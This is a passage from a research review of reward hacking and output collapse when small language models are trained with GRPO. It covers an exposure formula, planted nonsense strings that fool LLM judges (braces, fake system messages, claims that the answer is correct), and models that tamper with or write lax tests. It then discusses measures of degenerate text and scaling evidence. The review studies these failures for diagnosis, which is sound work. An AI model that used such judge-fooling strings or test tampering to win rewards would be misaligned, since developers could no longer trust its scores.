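Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turn this idea into a number that a developer can calculate before training. For each kind of worthless answer, they multiply the starting policy's propensity $\hat p$ to write it by the judge's false-positive rate (FPR) for it. Multiplying again by the number of rollouts per step, $N$, gives the average number of rewards the pattern earns per step at the start of training:

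$$\text{exposure} = N\,\hat p\,\mathrm{FPR}$$

With 256 rollouts per step, a pattern that the policy writes 2 percent of the time and the judge accepts 60 percent of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step. One that the policy writes 0.5 percent of the time and the judge accepts 90 percent of the time earns about 1.2. The first pattern collects rewards more than twice as fast, even though someone who audited only the judge would rank the second as the greater danger.

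Propensity is a property of the model and the false-positive rate of the reward, but a weak model doesn't necessarily have a high propensity. It may write only wrong answers that are real attempts at the problem, while a strong model can pick up a bad habit from its training data. Weak ability matters more because it makes the prompts harder for the model. Lyu and colleagues tested prompt difficulty separately.

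### An experiment with planted nonsense

Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The only reward came from a language-model judge, and there was no KL penalty. They used seven judges, four in the core experiment and three to test whether the results carried over. They tracked 14 kinds of worthless answer, including lone symbols, random characters, reasoning openers and bare claims that the answer is correct.

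The untouched model almost never wrote such answers, so Lyu and colleagues planted them. They briefly trained each starting policy with SFT on 2,000 of the model's own correct answers, after replacing some with worthless strings. Each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4.0 percent of the examples, and these shares rotated among the patterns across three starting policies, regardless of which patterns the judges accepted. This separated how often a policy initially produced a pattern from whether the judges accepted it. The two might otherwise be correlated, for example if a judge accepts a format that the policy happens to favour.

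Lyu and colleagues did 36 main runs of 300 steps each. They counted a pattern as exploited when its share of wrong but accepted answers rose by at least five percentage points and stayed there for two evaluations in a row. This happened in 12 runs. In all 12, the first pattern the policy exploited was the one with the highest exposure, which is the product of false-positive rate and propensity. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six of the runs and the highest propensity in only two. In five runs, it ranked highest on neither factor.

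Exposure has a smaller lead over the false-positive rate when predicting whether the policy exploits a pattern at all. In the 24 core runs, exposure ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 97.4 percent of the time, compared with 93.7 percent for the false-positive rate alone. So an audit of the judge already finds most of the dangerous patterns, but it is much worse at predicting which of them a policy will exploit first.

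Lyu and colleagues tested the product more directly in six further runs, planting only two patterns at a time. They chose each pair so that the pattern with the higher exposure was lower on one of the two factors. The pattern with the higher exposure won in all six runs, two of which are shown in the table.

| Judge | Planted pattern | Propensity (%) | False-positive rate (%) | Exposure | First exploited |
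|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Opening brace | 2.46 | 69 | 4.33 | Yes, at step 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | "Thought process:" | 0.66 | 86 | 1.46 | No |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | Claim that the answer is correct | 1.40 | 90 | 3.23 | Yes, at step 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | Fake system message | 1.87 | 30 | 1.43 | No |

Exposure also predicted roughly when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, exploited patterns were rewarded between 234 and 804 times before they took hold, and doubling the exposure roughly halved the time this took. The formula that Lyu and colleagues fitted predicts that the pattern rewarded 3.1 times per step would take hold at around step 90. The one rewarded 1.2 times per step would probably have stayed rare, since no pattern in the main runs took hold with an exposure below 1.92.

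The prediction covers only the first nonsense pattern to take over, which may not be the one left at the end of the run. In the run with the brace and "Thought process:", the policy first learned to write braces, but that opener had replaced them by the end. The judge accepts braces about 69 percent of the time, so once nearly every rollout is a brace, the group's average reward is about 0.69. Only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can then gain.

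Blocking a single pattern did little to prevent exploitation. In four repeat runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject one pattern, and the policy exploited another each time. Blocking the pattern that had originally dominated delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps.

These results also help explain why the policy of Huang and colleagues exploited a specially trained verifier but not the off-the-shelf model it came from. Lyu and colleagues used the same two judges. The trained verifier accepted an opening brace on 63 percent of problems and "Thought process:" on 61 percent, compared with 13 and 37 percent for the off-the-shelf model. When the same three starting policies were trained on hard prompts, all three exploited the trained verifier, but only one exploited the off-the-shelf model. Averages over many strings can hide such differences, because the acceptance rate for one string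 can differ from the average for its kind by up to 67 percentage points.

The trained verifier still graded ordinary answers better than the other, with a balanced accuracy of 97.9 percent against 93.3 percent. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that if a judge's errors are random, training improves the policy whenever the judge is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one. The trained verifier easily meets that condition, but its errors aren't random, and training moves the policy towards the outputs that the verifier misgrades.

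### Why hard prompts tip the balance

Lyu and colleagues sorted the training problems by how often the base model solved them in eight attempts. It solved hard problems once or twice and easy ones five to seven times. They compared twelve pairs of runs that differed only in whether the problems were hard or easy. In seven pairs, the model exploited the reward on the hard problems but not on the easy ones. In the other five, it did so on neither.

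Much of this follows from GRPO's advantage formula. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of a group of eight, the mean reward is $q$ and the sample standard deviation is $\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}$. An accepted rollout has a reward of 1, so its advantage is

$$A = \frac{1-q}{\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

This gives an accepted rollout an advantage of 2.47 when the judge accepts one rollout in eight, but only 0.54 when it accepts six. An accepted brace therefore has about 4.6 times as much influence when the other seven attempts failed as when six of the eight succeeded. In the runs, the easily fooled judges accepted about a fifth of responses on hard prompts and nearly two thirds on easy ones, which made the ratio about 2.6. Some variants of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation, which would reduce the gap but not close it, because the advantages in the two example groups would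 then be 0.875 and 0.25.

Rejected nonsense matters too, because it gets a negative advantage. Averaged over acceptances and rejections, the advantage of a pattern is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{\mathrm{FPR}-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

Take the pattern that the judge accepts 60 percent of the time. On hard prompts, with $q$ at 0.2, this expression is +1.0. On easy prompts, with $q$ at 0.65, it is about −0.1, so training makes the pattern slightly rarer. The judge and the pattern are the same in both cases. The only change is how often the policy's other answers succeed, and this decides whether writing nonsense is better or worse than trying. (A pattern with a 90 percent acceptance rate keeps a positive value in both cases, so easy prompts are no protection against a bad enough flaw.)

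Across the main runs, exploitation occurred only when the judge accepted nonsense, the policy sometimes wrote it and the prompts were hard:

| Judge | Planted nonsense | Prompts | Runs with exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six judges that accept some nonsense | Yes | Hard | 12 of 18 |
| Three of those judges | Yes | Easy | 0 of 9 |
| xVerify, which accepts almost none | Yes | Hard or easy | 0 of 6 |
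| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | No | Hard | 0 of 3 |

The rows for easy prompts and for xVerify are the best argument against choosing between the two explanations, because repairing the judge or switching to problems the model could solve would each have worked. Someone who tried only the first repair would conclude that the reward had been the problem, while someone who tried only the second would conclude that the model had been too weak. The comparison is weakened because the hard and easy problems came from partly different sources, and Lyu and colleagues did not repeat the training with problems from a single source.

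Difficulty can also make cheating more common before any training. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five much larger models on games with built-in loopholes, and most of them used the loopholes more often as the games got harder. The models were not learning during the test, so GRPO's formula can't explain the increase.

Making a task easy does not always stop a model from exploiting a flawed reward. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) rewarded Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct mostly for following writing instructions, but added a hidden bonus for using the word "silver". The word reached half of all responses after 38 training steps when the model had to satisfy every instruction at once, which it almost never managed. It took 47 steps when the instructions were very easy, and 58 and 77 steps in two moderately difficult versions.

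The two cases probably differ because a model can add "silver" to a good response, whereas a brace replaces the answer. When every rollout already follows the instructions, only the bonus distinguishes them, so it determines which ones GRPO reinforces. A brace can at best earn the same reward as a correct solution, so it offers little advantage when most solutions are correct.

The order of the prompts may also matter. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems that the models could pass by writing their own lax tests. Training on easy problems first led to widespread cheating earlier than many other orderings. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order concentrates the hard problems at the end, where few correct solutions compete with the cheating. If so, a developer who adds easy problems to help a weak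 model should mix them with the hard ones throughout training.

Deng and colleagues also found that the initial rate of cheating did not determine when cheating became dominant. The same initial rate can lead to very different outcomes when the learning rate, the number of rollouts or the order of the prompts changes. This is compatible with the exposure results, which compare patterns within one run.

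### How much depends on the planting

The main limitation of the exposure experiment is that Lyu and colleagues planted the nonsense. In 174,760 responses from the untouched model, they found only 19 that fitted any of their 14 patterns. Even a judge that accepted all 19 would have given fewer than 0.03 rewards per step, about a seventieth of the lowest exposure at which a pattern took hold. The three control runs without planted strings showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a flawed judge scores a model that sometimes writes nonsense, but not how a model would start writing it.

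Planted strings also made up an unrealistically large share of the SFT examples in the main runs, about a quarter. In the two-pattern runs they made up 3 to 3.8 percent, which could plausibly happen by accident. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe one way this can happen in *Countdown-Code*. They collected example solutions to an arithmetic game from a stronger model, which sometimes tampered with the tests when it couldn't find a solution. They kept every example that passed the tests, including those that passed by cheating, which made up about 1.2 percent of the data. After SFT on these examples, several models that had not cheated before learned to do so within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

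Even if a model very rarely produces the rewarded behavior before training, that may only delay exploitation. Prime Intellect also rewarded the same 1-billion-parameter model for using one particular word in stories about a forest. "Forgotten" appeared in 7.8 percent of stories before training and in half of them after 11 steps. "Copper" started at 0.31 percent and took 45 steps to reach half. "Tuesday" started at 0.16 percent and had reached 48 percent by step 100. If each step used 128 stories, "Tuesday" had an initial exposure of about 0.2, far below the 1.92 that seemed necessary in the other experiment. But the learning rate was 100 times as high and the model had no other instructions to satisfy, so 1.92 can't serve as a general safety threshold. The policy of Huang and colleagues also learned to exploit the trained verifier without anyone planting the exploit.

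In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) also worked with patterns that models produce naturally. They trained models with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters on decimal arithmetic, with a checker that rewarded correct answers and also any answer containing a chosen word or phrase. When the word was "Certainly", the models put it in front of mostly sound working, and accuracy levelled off below its usual maximum. With "python", accuracy fell to nearly zero because the models learned to write code and then make up its output.

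To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues compared the correctness of answers containing each phrase with that of other answers to the same question. Common phrases that tended to appear in wrong answers caused collapse. Rare phrases of that kind faded, even though the checker always accepted them. This supports the idea that propensity matters as much as the flaw in the reward. Exposure alone does not explain the damage, however, because two phrases with the same exposure can do very different amounts of it.

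A weak model and a flawed reward don't always make each other worse. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained three programming and general-purpose models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters against a standard set of short tests that accepts some wrong programs. In 12 to 14 percent of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed a stricter set of tests, so all the positive advantage went to programs that failed the stricter tests. Many of these programs really were wrong. Even so, the share of rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests did not grow over 400 steps. The model that Zhang studied most closely scored only 0.2 percentage points lower on new problems than it did after training on the stricter tests.

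The likely reason is that these errors don't transfer. A wrong program that passes the tests for one problem is useless on the next, whereas a brace can earn a high score from a judge on hundreds of problems. For one of the most persistent errors, Zhang found that all 55 wrong programs were different, so the model had not converged on a single exploit. A flaw that rewards the same short string on every prompt is much more dangerous than an equally frequent flaw that rewards a different answer each time.

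Even when a policy learns to exploit a judge, its output may read well. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models on school arithmetic against a judge that had no reference answers. The policy raised the judge's pass rate from 72 to 94 percent by writing plausible wrong answers, while true accuracy stayed at 20 percent.

### Can ability itself cause the problem?

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about ability. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters to move through small text grids, and compared the reward with a hidden score for the intended behaviour. In a boat race, for example, the model is supposed to complete laps, but it earns reward for entering certain tiles in the right direction. Models of all four sizes learned to step back and forth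 over a single tile. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, the reward settled at about 22 while the hidden score ended near zero. A policy that completes laps can score about 50.

Çağatan and Zhao blame the models' "initial competence". A model that can already read the grid and head for the nearest reward finds the shortcut immediately, and GRPO reinforces it before any rollout has found the intended route. Giving credit for individual steps, encouraging exploration in the prompt and showing the model more of its past moves did not solve the problem.

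The two studies agree that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the policy already samples. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy never wrote a brace, so it couldn't learn to exploit one. The models that never completed a lap couldn't learn to do so for the same reason.

They differ on whether ability protects a model or puts it at risk, but they concern different abilities. In the judge experiment, skill at mathematics protected the policy because correct answers competed with the nonsense, and writing a brace took no skill. In the boat race, the shortcut required some skill, and the models had just enough for it but were not good at the intended task. Before training, all four scored near the bottom in every environment that Çağatan and Zhao later used for training. For GRPO, a race in which no rollout completes a lap is much like a hard mathematics prompt, because no success at the intended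 task competes with the shortcut.

The evidence for the role of competence is also weaker. Lyu and colleagues changed the propensity directly and measured the effect, whereas Çağatan and Zhao inferred their explanation from the models' behaviour and did not vary competence by itself. The 14-billion-parameter training run on the boat race also stopped before it fully converged.

Another of their environments shows more clearly how weak ability and a flawed reward can act together. The model has to reach a goal on an island, loses one point per step, and ends the episode if it enters the water. Models with up to 7 billion parameters mistook the water for the goal and learned to walk into it, because they lost fewer points by drowning quickly than by wandering around without success. Reaching the goal scored far higher than drowning, so drowning was the better option only for models too weak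 to reach the goal. At 14 billion parameters, one run learned to reach the goal and scored close to the maximum, but this result was not consistent across runs.

These shortcuts are not degenerate output, since the models were still choosing valid moves. Incoherent text appeared only when Çağatan and Zhao tried to remedy the reward hacking by changing a training setting, adding an entropy bonus to force more exploration. A weight of 0.01 left the shortcuts in place, while a weight of 0.1 made the models write nonsense and sent the reward to large negative values.

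## How often does it happen, and is it rarer in larger models?

No one has established a general rate for how often reinforcement learning makes small language models write nonsense. To estimate one, researchers would have to train models of several sizes with the same recipe, repeat each run many times and count the runs that ended in nonsense. Studies that trained several sizes have mostly reported accuracy instead. Weak evidence suggests that larger models write cleaner text after training, but in one of the broadest comparisons, the model that wrote gibberish had 7 billion parameters, while a model with half a billion improved.

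### Measuring degenerate text

Any count depends on how researchers detect nonsense, and every automatic measure has blind spots. Repetition is the easiest kind to measure. Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026), in *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, used a score based on four-word sequences:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of different four-word sequences}}{\text{number of four-word sequences}}$$

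Kim and colleagues applied this repetition score to models that listen and talk at the same time, which fell into loops, silence or gibberish after several minutes of conversation. Reinforcement learning did not cause these failures, but detecting them is much the same problem as detecting nonsense that it does cause. They called a 32-word window repetitive if its score reached 0.30, which takes nine repeats among the window's 29 four-word sequences. They required two repetitive windows in a row, so that one repeated phrase did not count as a failure.

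This score misses nonsense that doesn't repeat. A stream of random digits, with each digit counted as a word, would score close to zero because its four-digit sequences rarely match. An answer such as "Thought process:" has no four-word sequence. A loop in which at least every fourth word changes, such as a counter, can also go undetected. The sampling method also affects repetition. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, versions of Qwen-2.5-0.5B trained with more random sampling often repeated themselves when the software later chose the most probable token every time.

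Response length is easy to log, but a collapse can make responses longer or shorter. *Reasoning Under 1 Billion* (2025) shows both under one reward function, with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct's answers growing excessively on GSM8K and shrinking on another mathematics dataset. Answers can also grow without becoming nonsense. *Ring-Zero* reports that its model's answers kept getting longer even on simple questions that it answered correctly at the first attempt.

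*SimpleRL-Zoo* measures the share of answers that hit the length limit separately from the average length of those that ended on their own. For most of its models, fewer than 5 percent of answers hit the limit. Mistral-7B-v0.1 had a much higher share, and when the researchers read its answers, they found incoherent text in a mixture of languages, which average length alone had not revealed. A high share is a reason to read the answers, but it doesn't prove that they are nonsense. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also hit the limit often, partly because it can handle only about 4,000 tokens.

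*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) counts a run as collapsed when its average reasoning length falls below a threshold, such as 500 tokens on a set of competition problems, and its accuracy stays at least 5 percent below its peak for at least 200 steps. A fixed rule like this makes counts comparable, but it would miss a model that collapses into endless repetition and include one that gives short, legible, wrong answers.

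Stray control tokens are easy to count exactly. Such counts would detect the empty tool calls that Hao and colleagues describe and the outputs in *CPGD* (2025), where some training methods reduced a 7-billion-parameter model to writing little more than the tag that opens its reasoning. They can't detect random digits or jumbled words. They can also raise false alarms, as with the 1.5-billion-parameter model in *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues, 2026), which rarely wrote well-formed reasoning tags but reliably put its code in properly marked blocks.

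Another approach is to measure how probable the text is under a second model, such as the reference model. This should expose very improbable strings like the one that Kwa and colleagues found. It works badly for loops, because a loop is easy to predict once it has started. Kim and colleagues tested perplexity using three outside language models. In their examples, gibberish full of repeated short words was far more predictable to GPT-2 (perplexity 3.5 to 5.2) than readable speech was (37 to 86). Across 2,750 one-minute stretches of speech, the perplexities of gibberish and readable speech overlapped so much that no cutoff could separate them.

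The entropy of the speaking model's predictions separated readable speech from gibberish well. In the same examples, it was at most 0.16 for readable speech and at least 3.4 for gibberish. This result probably doesn't carry over to reinforcement learning. The speech models wrote gibberish because their predictions of what came next had become uncertain, but Verma's 14-billion-parameter model produced its four-token outputs with near certainty, so a test for high entropy alone would not have flagged them.

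Language-model judges can recognize more kinds of nonsense than any single formula. Kim and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label transcripts as gibberish or not, and compared its labels with those of eight human listeners on 40 one-minute clips. Gemini flagged 20 clips, and a majority of listeners agreed on each one. It missed four others in which the listeners heard gibberish.

These figures are less reassuring than they look. The listeners considered only 16 clips normal, and a judge that wrongly flags 17 percent of normal speech would still have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none of them. The missed clips matter more. Kim and colleagues chose the sample so that the judge had flagged exactly half of it, and four of the 20 unflagged clips, or 20 percent, were gibberish. If the same held for a model whose outputs the judge flagged 5 percent of the time, the true rate of gibberish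 would be about 24 percent. (The clips came from two models that were known to collapse, so the judge would presumably miss less in the output of a healthy model.)

A judge's instructions also affect what it counts as nonsense. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) trained models without any reward. Each model learned to imitate the predictions it made when it saw an extra cue, and the updated model became the teacher for the next round. After enough rounds, the output degenerated. The researchers instructed their judge to label a response as degenerate if it was empty, contained only punctuation, was mostly one repeated word or phrase, or was unreadable, but not to treat text as broken just because it was short. A lone colon would count as degenerate, but "Thought process:" would probably pass.

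Abdel Sadek and colleagues excluded every model with a degeneracy rate above 5 percent from their results. This was sensible because they were measuring harmful answers, and broken text could have misled the judge that graded those answers. But it also removed the models that would show how often training goes wrong. Their comparison of Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters covers only harmful answers, so it doesn't show whether small models degenerate sooner.

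### The most direct comparison across sizes

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, compared text quality across the widest range of model sizes. They trained Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion, using learned reward models. GPT-4o then rated batches of each trained model's responses on two scales from 0 to 1, where higher scores mean worse text. One scale covered token artifacts, such as odd punctuation, repeated tokens and nonsensical text, and the other covered stylistic templates, such as responses that all begin or end the same way. The overall score is the average of the two.

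The smallest models had some of the worst scores (lower is better), 0.25 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.30 for Qwen3-0.6B. Among the Llama models, the score fell clearly with size. The Qwen3 scores also fell overall, but they rose slightly at 4 and 32 billion parameters, and the 14-billion-parameter model had the lowest.

A score of 0.25 doesn't mean that a quarter of the responses were nonsense, because a model with no token artifacts would get 0.25 if its score for templates was 0.50. This seems close to what happened with Llama-3.2-1B. GPT-4o found that its responses had no significant token artifacts but consistently ended by asking whether the user wanted more information. Nearly all of Qwen3-0.6B's responses began with "Unfortunately", and it occasionally produced artifacts, such as closing a message about a data breach with "The rest proceeds as usual." Even that sentence is coherent, though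 out of place, and many of the templated responses were truthful and readable.

The scores also come from policies that had to stay close to the reference model. Hollinsworth and colleagues continuously adjusted the penalty weight to hold the KL divergence near 0.15 at every size, partly to avoid reward hacking. If that figure refers to whole responses, it allows very little nonsense. For example, if the reference model writes some kind of nonsense once in a million responses, the policy could write it in at most about 1.7 percent of responses, even if all of its divergence came from that nonsense. If the figure is an average per token, the limit is much looser.

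Holding the divergence constant allows a fair comparison of sizes, since the same penalty weight lets models of different sizes drift by different amounts. In practice, though, developers usually fix the weight or use no penalty. The comparison therefore shows that small policies write somewhat more formulaic text after an equal, small amount of drift, but not which sizes collapse more often when drift is unconstrained.

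### Studies that trained several sizes

*SimpleRL-Zoo* comes closer to ordinary practice. It used GRPO to train ten base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and 0 otherwise. Average accuracy across six benchmarks rose for all ten models. It went from 12.1 to 20.9 percent for Qwen-2.5-0.5B and from 18.5 to 36.1 percent for Qwen-2.5-1.5B. Only Mistral-7B-v0.1 stood out for writing gibberish.

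Surprisingly, Mistral-7B-v0.1 also became much more accurate. Its GSM8K score rose from 21.2 to 75.0 percent, so it can hardly have written gibberish on more than a quarter of those problems. It reached only 15.8 percent on the harder MATH500 benchmark, so a much larger share of its answers there could have been nonsense. Its average accuracy more than tripled, so the run would have looked successful to anyone who checked only that figure.

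Other models in the same study also became unstable under different settings. When the reward subtracted a point for answers in the wrong format, Llama-3.1-8B's answers quickly got longer without improving, and training collapsed. Qwen-2.5-7B could follow the format from the start, but its accuracy and answer length still fell later in training. Even Mistral-Small-24B became unstable with one or four rollouts per prompt. Its answers quickly got longer without becoming more accurate, although this alone doesn't show that they were nonsense.

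The most systematic comparison of sizes is by Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics, using GRPO, a right-or-wrong reward and the same settings throughout. They repeated each configuration three times. The share of test problems that a model still got wrong, $L$, followed a simple law:

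$$\log L = -k(N)\,\log X + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

Here $X$ is the amount of computation or training data, $N$ is the number of parameters, $E(N)$ is the starting level for each size, and $K_{\max}$ and $N_0$ are fitted constants. The value of $k(N)$ determines how fast errors fall during training. It grows with model size but levels off, with diminishing gains beyond 32 billion parameters. The same law fitted Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

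This is good evidence that small size alone doesn't make a model collapse. Errors in a collapsed run would rise again and depart from the fitted line, but the fits explain more than 99 percent of the variation, even with models of 0.5 and 1 billion parameters included. The small models did learn, though more slowly. However, the law describes accuracy, so it can't rule out occasional nonsense among the wrong answers. It also can't show whether anyone discarded a failed run before fitting the curves.

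Ghosh and colleagues trained three models from different families, with 1.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, on mathematics, science questions and coding. They compared each trained model with its untrained version on other benchmarks. Scores improved in 58 of 72 comparisons for mathematics, 28 of 72 for science and reasoning, and 17 of 36 for coding. Each comparison covers one model, one group size, one benchmark and one way of scoring, averaged over two random seeds, so these counts aren't success rates for training runs. The 36 coding comparisons come from 12 training runs, and a lower score doesn't mean that a run collapsed.

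The 7-billion-parameter model's performance fell during the coding runs while its KL divergence rose. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that it collapsed into superficial patterns that earned high rewards, but they also describe the divergence as bounded and see no clear sign of instability. The model's outputs remained well structured, and its success rate on the hardest coding benchmark rose from 0.76 to 2.60 percent. The model seems to have become worse at some tasks and better at others without its output becoming nonsensical.

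The 1.5-billion-parameter model had the messiest text. Its reasoning on coding problems was long and often repetitive, and it tended to exceed the token limit. Yet the model also improved most consistently on the coding benchmarks. Accuracy and text quality therefore rank these models differently, so we can't use a study that reports only accuracy to count degenerate runs.

The table puts these studies next to two earlier ones that also trained several sizes. It covers only the main runs of each study.

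| Study | Parameters (billions) | Task | Reward | Main runs | Degenerate runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haque and colleagues | 0.07–0.41 | Three text collections | Learned reward model | 15 combinations | 0, with all repairs |
| Steringa | 0.5 and 1.5 | School arithmetic | Format and correctness | 20 | Coherence not graded |
| *SimpleRL-Zoo* | 0.5–32 | Mathematics | Correctness | 10 | 1, at 7 billion |
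| Tan and colleagues | 0.5–72 | Mathematics | Correctness | 63 | No count; none in the main results |
| Ghosh and colleagues | 1.5, 4 and 7 | Mathematics, science, coding | Several parts | 36 | No count |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | 0.6–405 | Workplace questions | Learned reward model | Usually 3 per setting | No count |

Only two rows contain a real count, and neither supports a precise rate. If the ten models in *SimpleRL-Zoo* failed independently and with equal probability, one failure in ten would be consistent with a rate anywhere from about 0.3 to 45 percent. Under the same assumption, no failures in 15 would be consistent with any rate up to about 22 percent. The second range lies almost entirely within the first, so the rows can't show whether tiny models fail more or less often than larger ones, even if their tasks and rewards were the same.

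A study designed to answer the question would need far more runs. If one model size collapsed in 20 percent of runs and another in 10 percent, researchers would need about 200 runs of each size to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Three repeats are enough to draw a learning curve, but a model that collapses in half its runs would still have a one-in-eight chance of not collapsing in any of the three.

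### Why size is hard to isolate

Models of the same size can behave very differently under different training methods. *CPGD* compares many methods on one 7-billion-parameter model that handles images and text. Training collapsed midway with ordinary GRPO and three related methods. Two simpler methods stayed numerically stable, but the model's outputs shrank to trivial ones that earned the format reward. Training did not collapse with a version of GRPO that added a penalty on how far each update moves the policy. A collapse rate for 7-billion-parameter models based on this study would depend almost entirely on which methods it included.

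The reward and the dataset matter just as much for smaller models. In *Reasoning Under 1 Billion*, a second reward function made the half-billion-parameter model's answers collapse in length on GSM8K but not on the other dataset. A third reward function, which uses a memory of earlier answers, avoided both kinds of collapse. Hao and colleagues' two tool-using models also failed in different ways, although they were almost the same size.

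Differences between model families can easily look like effects of size. Qwen2.5 models were trained on a lot of synthetic data before reinforcement learning, and according to *SimpleRL-Zoo*, even the base versions follow instructions well. This may explain why a Qwen model with half a billion parameters stayed coherent while a Mistral model 14 times its size did not. In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, the smallest model had already learned from a stronger model to write long chains of reasoning. Its answers on GSM8K were 450 to 500 tokens long, compared with 150 to 180 for the other two models, so its tendency to overrun the limit came at least partly from earlier training.

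The same task isn't equally hard for models of different sizes, so whether small models collapse more often may depend on whether the comparison uses the same problems for every model or problems that are equally hard for each. On the same problems, a smaller model usually succeeds less often, which weakens its training signal and makes flaws in the reward more dangerous. Much of that disadvantage should disappear when the problems are equally hard for each model.

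The two large mathematics studies differ in this respect. Tan and colleagues gave every model the same problems, ordered by how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could solve them. *SimpleRL-Zoo* used easy problems for Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Llama-3.1-8B, medium ones for Qwen-2.5-0.5B and hard ones for most of the others. The success of its smallest model therefore shows that half a billion parameters can be enough with suitable problems, but not that the model would have trained successfully on the data used for the 32-billion-parameter model.

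Settings that suit one model can harm another. After coding training, the 4-billion-parameter model of Ghosh and colleagues solved 6.28 percent of one set of programming problems at the first attempt, down from 8.79 percent before training. When they trained fewer of its weights and doubled the reward for correct code, it reached 11.83 percent. Without that result, the drop would have looked like a limit of the model. *SimpleRL-Zoo* used a KL penalty ten times as strong for its models above 14 billion parameters as for the rest, which could have made the larger models look more stable for reasons unrelated to size.

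A team that trains a larger policy may also choose a larger judge, and in some tests larger judges were easier to fool with empty answers. A higher collapse rate among larger policies could therefore be due to the judge rather than the policy's size.

Such failures also happen in larger models. The 106-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air fell into severe repetition during distillation. The trillion-parameter model in *Ring-Zero* exploited a loose format rule. Its responses quickly grew longer while the reward stayed flat, and the researchers switched to a stricter rule that required an end marker after the final tag. These cases don't show how often large models fail, because nobody counted the large runs that went well.

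Unpublished failed runs are probably the largest source of error in estimates of how often this happens. In preliminary experiments for *SimpleRL-Zoo*, elaborate prompts made the weaker models write large amounts of irrelevant or nonsensical text early in training. The researchers switched to simpler prompts for four models, including the two smallest, before the main runs. Their one case of gibberish among ten models therefore occurred after they had removed a known cause. A developer who starts with an untested prompt should expect a higher rate.

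The direction of this bias is hard to guess. Small runs are cheap, so practitioners do more of them, often with little tuning, and write about the strange results. Large runs are expensive, so teams probably watch them closely and step in before the output degenerates. Both habits would make small models look more fragile than they are. But researchers who publish a method for small models have a reason to show the configuration that worked and leave out the earlier failures.

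Even a complete record would depend on when each run stopped. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, a penalty on the length of wrong answers caused collapse. Stronger penalties usually made answers shrink sooner, but the exact time of collapse did not follow the strength of the penalty. *CPGD* warns that early stopping or a low learning rate can hide an instability without removing it. One of the Qwen3-1.7B runs with mismatched software took more than 1,600 steps to lose nearly all its reward, so a study that trained every model for 100 steps would probably have counted it as a success.

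## Which tests tell the causes apart?

A developer whose model has started writing nonsense can often narrow down the cause without any new training. Reading saved outputs and scoring a few strings by hand take very little time or computation. Sampling from the starting model or saved checkpoints needs some computing time, and repeating the run with one thing changed can take days. The table lists the tests roughly from quickest to slowest, with the result to expect under each cause.

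| Test | Reward problem | Capability problem | Training fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read outputs beside their rewards | Nonsense earns more than the rest of its group | Almost everything earns zero, or the text is incoherent from the first step | Nonsense earns less than the rest, yet spreads |
| Score nonsense and good answers by hand | Nonsense scores as high as good answers | Good answers score higher | Good answers score higher |
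| Sample the starting model | Coherent, with some success | Incoherent, or almost no success | Coherent, with some success |
| Pick the best of *n* samples | The picks include nonsense | Even the best picks fail | The picks are good |
| Compare the reward with a trusted checker | Reward rises, checker's score doesn't | Both stay low | Both fall |
| Change the prompt format | Ability may return | Ability is low in every format | Ability may return |
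| Match the software, lower the learning rate or raise precision | Nonsense returns later | Success stays rare | Nonsense disappears |
| Use a larger policy with the same reward | Nonsense may appear, or the policy may never sample it | Output is coherent and succeeds | Training may break again |
| Use a trusted reward with the same policy | Nonsense disappears | Success stays rare | Nonsense remains |
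| Mixed cases | Nonsense scores well, but easier prompts also stop it | Success is rare, but a repaired reward also stops the nonsense | A lower learning rate stops it, but so does a stronger starting model |

### Reading and scoring the outputs

The most useful outputs come from the steps just before nonsense became common. By the end of a collapse, all the rollouts in a group often earn the same reward, so the log no longer shows what drove the change. For each rollout, a developer needs the full text with its control tokens, the reward, the advantage, the length, and whether the answer hit the length limit.

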